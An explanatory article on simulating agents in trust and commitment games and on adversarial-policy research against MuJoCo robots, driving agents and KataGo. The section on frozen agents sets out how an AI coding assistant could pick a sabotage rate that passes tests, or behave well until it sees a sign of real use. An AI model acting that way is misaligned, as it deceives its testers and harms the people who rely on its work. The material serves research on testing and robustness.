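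Withholding the random draws protects the password, since its owner can generate it at random and the partner learns only that every password is equally likely. This weaker kind of simulation is useless in the simple trust game, even though Alice can learn from it how likely the robot is to cheat her, which is mainly what she wants to know.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues use slightly different payoffs. If Alice trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates, each of them earns 20, and if it defects she loses 100 and he gains 100. Simulation costs 2. Suppose Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. He could send one that cooperates 99% of the time instead, and Alice, having read the probabilities, would still trust it. The same reasoning takes him further down. With cooperation probability $p$, trust is worth

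$$20p - 100(1 - p) = 120p - 100$$

to Alice, which is positive as long as $p$ is above 83.3%. She needs 85% to earn back the cost of simulating, but by the time she decides she has already spent that money, so she will accept anything down to 83.3%. Bob therefore goes down to 83.3%, where trust is worth nothing to her and simulating leaves her 2 worse off. She stops simulating, and without simulation she walks out.

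If Alice learns only the odds that Bob will defect, he can defect just rarely enough that she still accepts. He can't do this if she learns the actual draw, because she catches each defection. The proof extends to any game in which the robot sees Alice's choice before acting, provided the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both it and Alice.

Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice has something to choose between full trust and leaving. Suppose she can hold her money in a safer jurisdiction with higher taxes, without the robot knowing. Each of them then earns only 10 if the robot cooperates, but if it defects she loses 25 and he gains 25. Full trust is better for her than partial trust only if

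$$20p - 100(1 - p) \ge 10p - 25(1 - p)$$

which requires $p$ to be at least 75/85, or 88.2%. Below that she switches to partial trust, and Bob's average drops from 29.4 to 11.8. He stops at 88.2%, where Alice still makes 5.9 before the cost of simulating.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly sends that robot and occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise gives partial trust. With a simulation cost of 2, the payoffs imply that Bob sends the defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates about 31% of the time. Their average payoffs are 3.4 for Alice and 17.2 for Bob. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games with graded trust, as long as Bob earns enough from cooperating under full trust.

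### The advantage of commitment

The simulated player in the commitment game gained by going right, which it would never have done unobserved. Economists call this the advantage of commitment. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved how far this advantage extends in finite two-player games. The leader commits to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. The follower sees these probabilities but not the action drawn, and plays a best response.

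Unless the game has special ties, the leader's equilibrium payoff is then a single number, at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game played without commitment. If there are ties, the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, as the same two researchers wrote in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004). The top of the interval is at least as high as the leader's best Nash payoff, and the bottom at least as high as the worst. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, add that the leader can guarantee the bottom of the interval. Most of these conclusions fail with three or more players.

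In games without special ties, the reason is that the leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is a best response to that. If the follower has other best responses that are worse for the leader, the leader can shift its probabilities slightly to make the one it prefers the follower's only best response.

In the commitment game, the simulated player earns 2 by committing to go right every time, but it can average almost 2.33 by randomizing and going left just under a third of the time, because "up" is still the simulator's best response. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this advantage of mixing with a nearly identical game. Mixing no longer guarantees the higher average if the simulator sees the randomly chosen move before responding, and the same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors.

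In a zero-sum game, the leader's best commitment is its minimax strategy, so it gains nothing by committing. Commitment can't help much in a prisoner's dilemma either, because each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so the follower will defect against any leader. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language-model agents, excludes commitment from its tests on these grounds, but the argument covers only some of its games. In its trust game, both payoffs rise from 4 to 10 if the player who receives the investment commits to sharing the returns.

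Another of their games is the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price and the one who names the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense. In the only equilibrium, both name the lowest price available. In the four-price version, a leader who names 2, 4 and 5 dollars with roughly equal probability makes 4 the follower's best response, and both then earn about 3.33 dollars instead of 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis likewise find that commitment brings both players close to the best joint outcome. Tewolde and colleagues leave simulation as a future addition to their framework, so their results with language models don't bear on it directly.

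The theorem is about a leader who picks the best strategy to be seen playing, and a trained agent hasn't made that choice. Ordinary training in the commitment game would teach it to go left, because left always gives a higher payoff against a given opponent, and an opponent who read that policy would hold its payoff to 1. An assistant trained to earn as much as possible from clients who have already trusted it would learn to defect, and a client who simulated it would walk out. To get the advantage, a developer has to train or select the policy against opponents who respond to it, since releasing a copy afterwards only exposes the policy that training produced.

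Even a deliberate commitment can fail if others observe it imperfectly or must pay to observe it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that slight noise in observing the leader's choice removes the leader's advantage entirely. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this holds only if players may not randomise. If they may, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, including models of competing firms, a small cost of observing the choice brings payoffs back to what they would be if nobody could observe it. The simple trust game fails in much the same way when simulation reveals only probabilities. Alice won't pay to confirm what she can already predict, and Bob has no reason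 to cooperate once he knows she isn't simulating him.

### How well frozen agents fit the model

Simulating an agent is useful to a tester only if it is the same agent the tester later deals with. Freezing the agent helps with this. Someone who tests a downloaded Go program and later plays against the same download, with the same settings, knows that the policy is identical. If the system runs on a company's own servers, the tester has to trust the company, which could supply false code or change the agent after the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HP printers that accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a firmware update.

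The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. A Go network that receives only the board position and recent moves meets this condition, because its input doesn't show whose computer it is running on. Agents that receive more information about their surroundings may not meet it. The best-known failure is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. An agent can also behave differently in tests without planning to. In one experiment that Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues recount, researchers tried to weed out digital organisms that replicated quickly, and the population evolved to replicate slowly in the test episodes and quickly elsewhere.

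They also calculate how much depends on this condition. A company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no sabotage, uses it 10,000 times. Suppose the assistant gains one point for each act of sabotage after release and nothing otherwise. If it can't tell tests from real use, it has to sabotage with the same probability $p$ in both, and its best choice maximises

$$(1 - p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p$$

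The solution is $p = 1/1001$. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it sabotages about ten of the 10,000 uses. If it can tell tests from real uses, it passes every test and sabotages every real use.

The tester can be nearly as badly off when the assistant can only sometimes tell that it isn't being tested. Suppose some real uses contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, and tests never do. The assistant may then do best by behaving well until it sees the sign. If it does this, running more tests won't catch it.

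The model also assumes that a player who simulates can find a best response and will play it. In the trust game, the player can find it by reading one row of a small table, but in Go the player has to train an adversary, which accounts for most of the cost $c$ and may fail.

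## Experiments with simulated robots

Research on adversarial policies largely starts with Gleave and colleagues, who released their study in May 2019 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. They attacked robots that another team had trained. In 2018, Bansal and colleagues had built a set of two-player games in the physics simulator MuJoCo and published the agents that played them. Gleave and colleagues used four of the games:

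- In You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by reaching the finish line, and the blocker wins by preventing it.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed close to the goal.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet on a round arena, and the one still standing after the other has fallen wins.
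- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

Each of these robots receives the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The robots have no cameras, so "seeing" the opponent means receiving the positions of the opponent's joints.

The victims were one runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ants. Each had trained against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, where a timestep is one round of observing and acting.

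### How the adversaries learned

The attackers had black-box access and trained their adversaries with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO runs the current policy through a batch of games and trains a second network to estimate, at each moment, how well the game is likely to go. PPO credits an action if the game then goes better than the second network estimated.

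Write $\hat{A}_t$ for the credit of the action at time $t$, and $\rho_t$ for the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO adjusts the policy's weights to increase the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 0.8, 1.2)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_t$ between 0.8 and 1.2, so raising the probability of a good action by more than a fifth in one round brings no further gain. This limit is useful because the credits come from games that the old policy played, and they become unreliable once the new policy behaves very differently.

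The adversary's reward depended only on the result of the match, not on standing, running or blocking. Unlike the chess attackers that never won a game, these adversaries evidently won often enough early in training to start learning.

Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3% of its victim's training. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim from different random starting points and reported the best, for a total of 100 million timesteps per victim, or between 7% and 15% of the victim's training. They also tested 100 combinations of training settings on two of the games. Reporting the best of five is a reasonable way to measure the threat, since an attacker needs only one adversary that works, but it gives little information about how often a single training run succeeds.

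### Results in the four games

The attack worked best in You Shall Not Pass. The adversary collapsed into a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker, which had far more practice against this runner.

In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper never stood up, yet it did better than ordinary trained goalkeepers against most of the kickers. In Sumo Humans, an adversary that falls loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. The first victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The kneeling adversaries won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than ordinary trained opponents did. The attack did poorly against the ant robots.

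To test whether any unfamiliar opponent could disrupt victims that had only faced trained ones, Gleave and colleagues also ran them against an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the two sumo games. The runner in You Shall Not Pass could therefore cope with a blocker that lay still or flailed about, so the particular way the adversary lay on the ground must have mattered.

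In Kick and Defend, the random and motionless goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of games. Kickers miss that often without being attacked, so ordinary misses can explain much of an adversary's success in this game.

### Blinding the victim

An adversary can beat a runner by getting in its way or by affecting what it observes. To separate these two effects, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's readings of its opponent's joints with fixed values typical of the start of a game. They changed nothing else about the runner and used the same adversary.

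Blinding the runner raised the ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, however, the runner went from losing 86% of games to winning 99% once blinded. It could evidently control its legs well enough to cross the line, and information about the opponent had made it fall.

A trained network can do worse on average when it has more information, unlike an ideal reasoner, which can always ignore what it does not need. The network has learned to react to its opponent's joints in ordinary games, and those reactions can be harmful in other situations.

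The experiment does not show that a blind runner would be safe, because the adversary had trained against the sighted runner. Another adversary trained against the blinded runner might learn to obstruct it physically. When the researchers retrained the sighted runner to resist the first attack, new adversaries learned to trip it.

Gleave and colleagues reported a similar trend in the other games, but a later replication found it in only two of the four games. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) blinded victims playing against adversaries trained with the original method and with their own new method. The table gives the percentage of games the adversary won before and after the victim was blinded.

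| Game | Original method: before → after | New method: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 55 → 3 | 86 → 6 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52 → 3 | 74 → 2 |
| Sumo Humans | 35 → 32 | 47 → 33 |
| Sumo Ants | 9 → 5 | 14 → 13 |

In the first two games, blinding the victim almost eliminates the adversary's wins. In Sumo Humans the adversary keeps most of its wins, so it must be winning largely by other means. Different rules may explain part of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues describe sumo rules under which a robot that falls off without contact only draws, whereas Gleave and colleagues had changed the win condition so that an adversary could win without touching its victim. An attack that works only through the victim's observations therefore scores better under the changed rule.

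### Fewer joints to move

Image classifiers tend to be easier to fool when their inputs contain more numbers. Gleave and colleagues expected simulated robots to be easier to fool when the adversary controls more of their input, because it can then try more combinations. A humanoid opponent's joint positions add 24 numbers to the victim's observations, while an ant's add 15. The adversaries' much lower win rate in Sumo Ants fits this prediction.

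This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two bodies, which also differ in other ways. A four-legged robot is harder to topple than a two-legged one, and it may stay upright through a series of bad actions that would make a humanoid fall. A better-controlled experiment would keep the body the same and vary how many of the opponent's joints the victim can observe.

### The victim's internal activity

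The third line of evidence is the activity inside the victims' networks. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 values from each victim's network at every step, over 20,000 steps against an ordinary opponent. They fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions to these recordings, then used it to estimate how probable the victim's activity was against other opponents.

Of all the opponents, the adversary produced the least probable activity in the victim's network. In most games, unfamiliar but ordinary opponents produced activity nearly as probable as fresh recordings against the original opponent. In a two-dimensional map of one kicker's activity, games against the adversary were clearly separated from ordinary ones and were more spread out than even games against a random opponent.

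Unusual activity alone cannot explain the losses, though. The random opponent produced activity almost as improbable as the adversary did, yet it won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Humans, ordinary trained opponents that the victim had not faced before produced activity as improbable as the random opponent did. The adversary evidently causes unfamiliar activity that happens to lead the victim's network to bad actions, whereas most unfamiliar activity is less harmful. The recordings do not show which features of the adversary's posture have this effect, or why the resulting actions make the runner fall.

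### Rewarding the attacker for changing the victim's actions

Plain PPO training rewards the adversary for winning, so the adversary has to learn by trial and error that confusing the victim is a good way to win. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) rewarded the confusion directly in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker cannot inspect the victim's network but knows the victim's observations and actions.

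From this record, the attacker trains two networks. $F$ imitates the victim's policy, and $H$ predicts what the victim will observe next, given its present observation $o_\nu$ and both players' actions. The attacker can then estimate how the victim would react to an alternative action $\hat{a}_\alpha$ by the adversary. Write $o'_\nu$ and $a'_\nu$ for the observation and action of the victim that actually followed. Training adds this term to the PPO objective:

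$$\big\lVert F(H(o_\nu, a_\nu, \hat{a}_\alpha)) - a'_\nu \big\rVert_1 - \big\lVert H(o_\nu, a_\nu, \hat{a}_\alpha) - o'_\nu \big\rVert_1$$

The term is large when the alternative action would change the victim's next action a lot but its observation only a little. The term's weight rises at moments when the victim's choice seems to depend heavily on the adversary. The attacker estimates that dependence by calculating how sensitive $F$'s output is to each part of its input.

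In You Shall Not Pass, the new adversaries won an average of about 60% of games over eight training runs, compared with 50% for the original method. They reached 50% after 11 million timesteps, while the original method needed 20 million. The improvement depended on the timing of the extra reward, since the method did no better than the original when the reward's weight was constant and won about 40% when the weight was random.

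Wu and colleagues also replaced the imitation $F$ with the victim's real network, and the results hardly changed. White-box access cut the training needed tenfold in the football experiment of Casper and colleagues, but those adversaries received the victim's internal activity as an input while they played. Here the real network only improved an estimate that was already good enough, so the result is weak evidence about white-box access in general.

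The 50% for the original method is far below the published 86%. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to sensitivity to starting conditions, but the 86% is also the best of five runs, while the 50% is an average over eight. Guo and colleagues' copy of the original attack also won about half its games. A single run of the original method therefore cannot be expected to do much better than the ordinary blocker's 47%, and an attacker who wants a result like 86% should plan for several runs.

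### What the game pays the attacker for

Guo and colleagues changed the training goal in a different way. They point out that the games' scoring is not exactly zero-sum. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that stops the runner earns 1,000 points if it stays standing but nothing if it falls. The runner loses 1,000 points either way. Training a blocker to maximise its own points therefore favours staying on its feet, even if lying down would stop the runner more often.

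Their attacker instead maximises the difference between its own expected total reward and the victim's, $V_\alpha - V_\nu$. It trains a separate network to estimate each total, and limits the size of each update so that, in theory, the difference never shrinks. A version without that limit did worse in every game. Averaged over six runs, the full method's win rate was 24 percentage points higher than the original attack's in You Shall Not Pass, 15 points higher in Sumo Humans and 8 points higher in Kick and Defend. Training took about 1.4 times as long.

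In Sumo Ants, the adversary instead learned to jump off the arena, which counts as a draw if the robot has not touched its opponent. It avoided defeat in about 88% of games, mostly by drawing. Only the new method would encourage this strategy, because of how the game is scored. A win scores 1,000 points and a loss −1,000, but a draw also gives both players −1,000. An attacker trained only on its own score therefore gains nothing by drawing instead of losing. The new method uses the difference between the players' scores, which is 0 for a draw and −2,000 for a loss, so a draw is much better than a loss.

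Blinding the victim did not affect this tactic because the rule would work against any opponent. The rule is a flaw in the game, so the tactic's success is not evidence of a flaw in the victim's policy.

The paper's supplement reproduces a reviewer's objection that the original attack was always meant to minimise the victim's reward, so the comparison misrepresents it. Guo and colleagues responded by testing an attacker that did only that. This attacker was often about as good as the new method at preventing the victim from winning, but it won less itself. They also changed the video game StarCraft II to give points only for winning, drawing and losing, with no intermediate rewards, and both methods then did equally well. Much of the new method's advantage probably comes from games in which earning more points does not necessarily mean beating the opponent.

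Guo and colleagues also attacked a kicker that chose at random between two trained policies before each game. The adversary still won about 80% of the time. A fixed mixture of two frozen policies is also a frozen policy, so the attacker can train against it in the same way, although the best adversary may win less often than it would against either policy alone.

### An attacker with partial control

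Someone who hijacks a robot may not control it all the time, and a robot that lies in a heap is easy to spot. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, gave the attacker a budget $\epsilon_\pi$ between 0 and 1. At each step, the opponent follows the attacker's policy $\tilde{\pi}_\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon_\pi$ and its ordinary policy $\hat{\pi}_\alpha$ the rest of the time:

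$$\pi_\alpha = (1 - \epsilon_\pi)\,\hat{\pi}_\alpha + \epsilon_\pi\,\tilde{\pi}_\alpha$$

With a budget of 1, this is the attack that Gleave and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues prove that a small budget limits the damage. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the victim's expected total can change by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The guarantee is weak for long games. With the discount of 0.99 used in the MuJoCo attacks, the victim's total can never exceed 100, while the bound comes to 20,000 times the budget. It therefore excludes nothing unless the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200.

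Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in RoboSumo, a set of wrestling games between multi-legged robots called ants, bugs and spiders. They scored the attacker by its win rate plus half its draw rate, so an even match would give 0.5. Against victims without any defence, the attacker scored 0.59 with a budget of 0.3, 0.78 with a budget of 0.7, and 0.90 with full control.

They also compared what the victim observed when it faced a partly controlled opponent and a fully controlled one with the same win rate. The partly controlled opponent kept the victim's observations much closer to those of an ordinary game. A defender who watches for collapsed robots could miss this kind of attack, although its maximum win rate is lower.

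Other researchers have tried to train the attacker more effectively. *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (2022) adds curiosity, which usually means a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) use imitation learning because earlier adversaries learned only from their own games against the victim.

### Vehicles and bystanders

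Behzadan and Munir used an adversarial car against autonomous vehicles before Gleave and colleagues published, and more recent work has returned to driving. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a driving agent that learned among cars following fixed rules and trains a surrounding car to make that agent fail, which lowers the agent's total reward. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) train an attacker against driving policies, starting by having it imitate demonstrations of successful attacks. Further training penalises the attacker for straying far from the behaviour it imitated, which makes learning more stable and raises the collision rate.

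Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained adversaries that share the victim's surroundings but neither compete with it nor take part in its task. These bystanders cannot see the victim's rewards, so they are rewarded for visible signs of its failure, such as damage or delay. Because they also see only part of the scene, a network with memory estimates this reward from their observations so far. In a driving simulator, the bystanders reduced the victims' success rate by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection.

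These numbers are harder to interpret than a robot's losses at sumo. A car that drives into another, even if it crashes itself, can cause a collision that no driver could avoid. To show a flaw in the victim, an experiment would also have to show that a better policy could have avoided the crash in the same traffic.

Other recent studies train attackers mainly to make the attacked agent more robust. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains a humanoid's movement policy against a learned attacker whose goal, like that of Guo and colleagues, is a difference between two totals. It rejects a purely zero-sum goal because attackers trained that way do not reliably keep improving. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) alternates between training a driving policy and training an attacker that uses perturbations, in a task where the car must turn left across traffic.

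### Weak victims and unstable bodies

One objection to the MuJoCo results is that the robots were not very good. The kickers failed up to half the time against a motionless goalkeeper, and nobody has shown that the agents match human skill at anything. Two-legged robots also fall easily, so an attacker has to provoke only a few bad actions.

Poor balance or a poor body alone does not explain the runner's losses to the adversary, because either would have shown up in its other games too. The runner beat random and motionless blockers more than 99% of the time, so it did not fall over by itself, and after it was blinded it beat the adversary just as reliably. Instability probably does make mistakes more harmful, which would help explain why the ants were so much harder to beat.

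Wu and colleagues also attacked an agent that plays a simulated version of the table-tennis game Pong, where players have no bodies to topple. Their adversary won nearly every game, and one trained with the original method won about 90%. But they did not blind the victim or check whether weaker players could beat the adversary, so it may have won by being the better player. The same could be true of the high-scoring adversaries in RoboSumo.

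Guo and colleagues measured the effect of the victim's strength more directly. They stopped self-play early to produce mediocre agents, which won only 18% of games against the fully trained ones. They then trained adversaries against the mediocre agents and tested them against both groups. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversaries won 93% of games against the mediocre victim and 77% against the fully trained one. In Kick and Defend they won 88% and 70%, and in Sumo Humans 55% and 50%. The fully trained victims lost less often, but some of the difference must come from the adversaries having trained only against the mediocre agents.

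So most of the vulnerability remained despite a considerable gain in ordinary playing strength. However, the victims covered only a narrow range of strength. In the four MuJoCo games, all three teams took their main victims from the agents published by Bansal and colleagues, and none tested a far stronger victim.

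## Experiments against superhuman Go programs

Go programs are much stronger victims than the simulated robots. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and Lee came to regard such programs as unbeatable (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*). KataGo, the program that Wang and colleagues attacked, is even stronger.

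### Go and how KataGo plays it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones do not move once placed. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points beside the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, normally cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at the same time.

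A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores the points they occupy or surround (their territory), and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

The main attack on KataGo captures a ring of stones. Suppose Black's stones form a closed ring around a few white stones and seem to have trapped them. White may still be able to surround the ring from the outside, and the ring then needs eyes or enough liberties to survive. If it runs out of liberties, White captures all of it at once, which usually decides the game.

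KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network has two main outputs. Its policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and its value head estimates the probability of winning from the current position. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. To decide where to add the next one, it starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At each position $x$ where KataGo is to move, it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

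$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the value head's average estimate over the positions examined after $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy head's probability for $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. $N(x)$ and $N(c)$ are the numbers of positions examined so far from $x$ and from $c$ onwards. The first term favours moves that have looked good, and the second favours moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has hardly explored. On the opponent's turns, the search does the same calculation from the opponent's side. When the search reaches its limit on the number of positions examined, called visits, KataGo tends to play the move it has explored most. With a limit of one visit, there is no search and the policy head alone chooses the move.

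KataGo learned by self-play. Its policy head was trained to imitate the moves its search chose, and its value head was trained to predict the winner.

Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that from about 128 visits it plays better than any human. At 512 visits, they estimate that it is more than 600 rating points above the top-ranked player, which would mean winning about 97% of games. They got these figures by linking results between programs, starting from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The calculation assumes that strength is transitive, so it applies to ordinary play and not to games against an opponent trained to exploit KataGo.

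### Training against a frozen KataGo

The team adapted KataGo's training program so that the adversary played against a frozen KataGo instead of against itself. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because learning from the others would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The researchers built several versions of the search that predicts the victim's replies:

- A-MCTS-S draws each reply from the victim's policy head. This is almost exactly right for a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates one that does.
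- A-MCTS-S++ also copies KataGo's habit of averaging the policy head's output over rotated and reflected boards.
- A-MCTS-R runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns. It is the most accurate version, but it multiplies the cost by the victim's number of visits. An adversary with 600 visits that fully simulated a victim with 4,096 would need about 2.5 million evaluations per move.

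The researchers trained with A-MCTS-S, which takes little computation. They also gave the adversary a much smaller network than KataGo's, so each evaluation takes about a fiftieth as much computation.

The adversary loses almost every game at first because its weights start out random. The chess attackers that Timbers and colleagues trained never got past this stage. KataGo's training method helps because the network also learns to predict details such as which player will end up owning each point on the board, so the adversary learns something about Go even from games it loses.

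The researchers also trained the adversary against easier victims first. KataGo's developers have published snapshots of the network from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early snapshot and move to a later one each time it won more than half its games. Once it reached the final network, the researchers could raise the number of visits in steps.

### Winning by a pass

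The first adversary to succeed, the pass-adversary, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The pass-adversary secures one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture those stones, but it passes before capturing them. The adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the Tromp-Taylor computer rules used for these games, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The weak stones therefore keep most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary scores its corner in full.

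In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's own value head, which had trained on such games, predicted the results almost perfectly, so networks of this kind can learn to judge these positions.

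Wang and colleagues also tried simple scripted attacks, to test whether any unusual play could beat KataGo. One that placed stones at random around the edge won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, mainly because White gets 6.5 extra points. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game it played without search against the edge attack and against an opponent that played random legal moves.

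The pass-adversary fails once KataGo uses a small amount of search. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games with A-MCTS-S and 88% with the exact A-MCTS-R. At 16 visits, even A-MCTS-R won only 8%, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

### Winning by capturing a ring

To find out whether KataGo had other weaknesses, the researchers blocked this one by changing its code so that it passed only when all its remaining legal moves lay in territory it had already secured. The pass-adversary then lost all 1,600 of its test games. The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, first against a very early snapshot playing without search and eventually against the final network at 131,072 visits.

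The result was the cyclic-adversary, which wins by capturing a ring. It used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

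The adversary had trained only against the patched program, so its success against the original shows that the patch didn't cause the weakness. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, which is far too slow for practical use.

The last two win rates are rough because each comes from only 50 games. The gap between 82% and 72% is only a little larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. To finish the games in reasonable time, the researchers split the search over 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million. More threads tend to weaken a program at a given number of visits, so the ten-million-visit victim was probably somewhat weaker than its visit count suggests.

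The adversary usually wins or loses by a large margin, because it either captures a huge group or has given away most of the board for nothing. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight of the games against an opponent using ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

The adversary developed this strategy during training. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, reviewed sample games from different stages. Early on, the adversary beat weak snapshots of KataGo without a consistent strategy. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, then capturing the group unexpectedly. This worked against the final network without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. The adversary began relying mainly on rings at around 270 million steps.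 It began to beat victims with a lot of search only towards 500 million steps, when it had learned to set traps that closed more slowly.

### A game move by move

Pelrine also analysed one of the cyclic-adversary's wins in detail. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits, and a slightly earlier version of the adversary played White.

The adversary plays badly from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a human expert in its place would also have a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary begins a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones are dead, meaning KataGo could capture them whenever necessary. Elsewhere the adversary stays near the edges, so KataGo builds up strength in the centre. Pelrine suspects that this strength helps the adversary later, because KataGo tends not to respond to moves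 in areas where it is already strong.

From move 74, the adversary uses the dead stones as the core of its trap. KataGo's stones close around them in a loop, and the adversary surrounds the loop over the next hundred moves or so. KataGo could still save the loop with one straightforward move, and would then win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after the adversary's move 189 the loop cannot escape. The adversary wins by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

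The adversary doesn't always carry out the plan well. In all ten losses that Pelrine examined, it had set up a ring or something very close to one. In four, it could have captured the ring within a move or two but didn't, in some cases because A-MCTS-S++ had assumed that KataGo wouldn't defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. This may have been luck, because most of its moves were also consistent with how a program routinely plays when far ahead.

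### KataGo's estimates while it loses

For most of a typical game that it loses, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. This estimate then drops sharply, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimate of the result changes more slowly and is less extreme.

In some games KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swings back and forth. In one game that it played with 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the group at move 273.

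David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested an explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from a point and its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to pass partial totals from stone to stone over many layers. In the forum discussion *Go has been un-solved*, Wu describes a simple way it might do this, in which each stone's liberties are added to the total arriving from one side and the sum is passed on to the other. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can go round more than once, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly. After two circuits, a ring with four liberties would look like one with eight, and the network would rate it much safer than it is.

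A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, and training put little pressure on the network to learn one. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. He found that the misjudgement disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the stones inside it are still surrounded. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation. However, a Go program that the researchers built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, also loses to the attack, so convolution can't be the whole cause.

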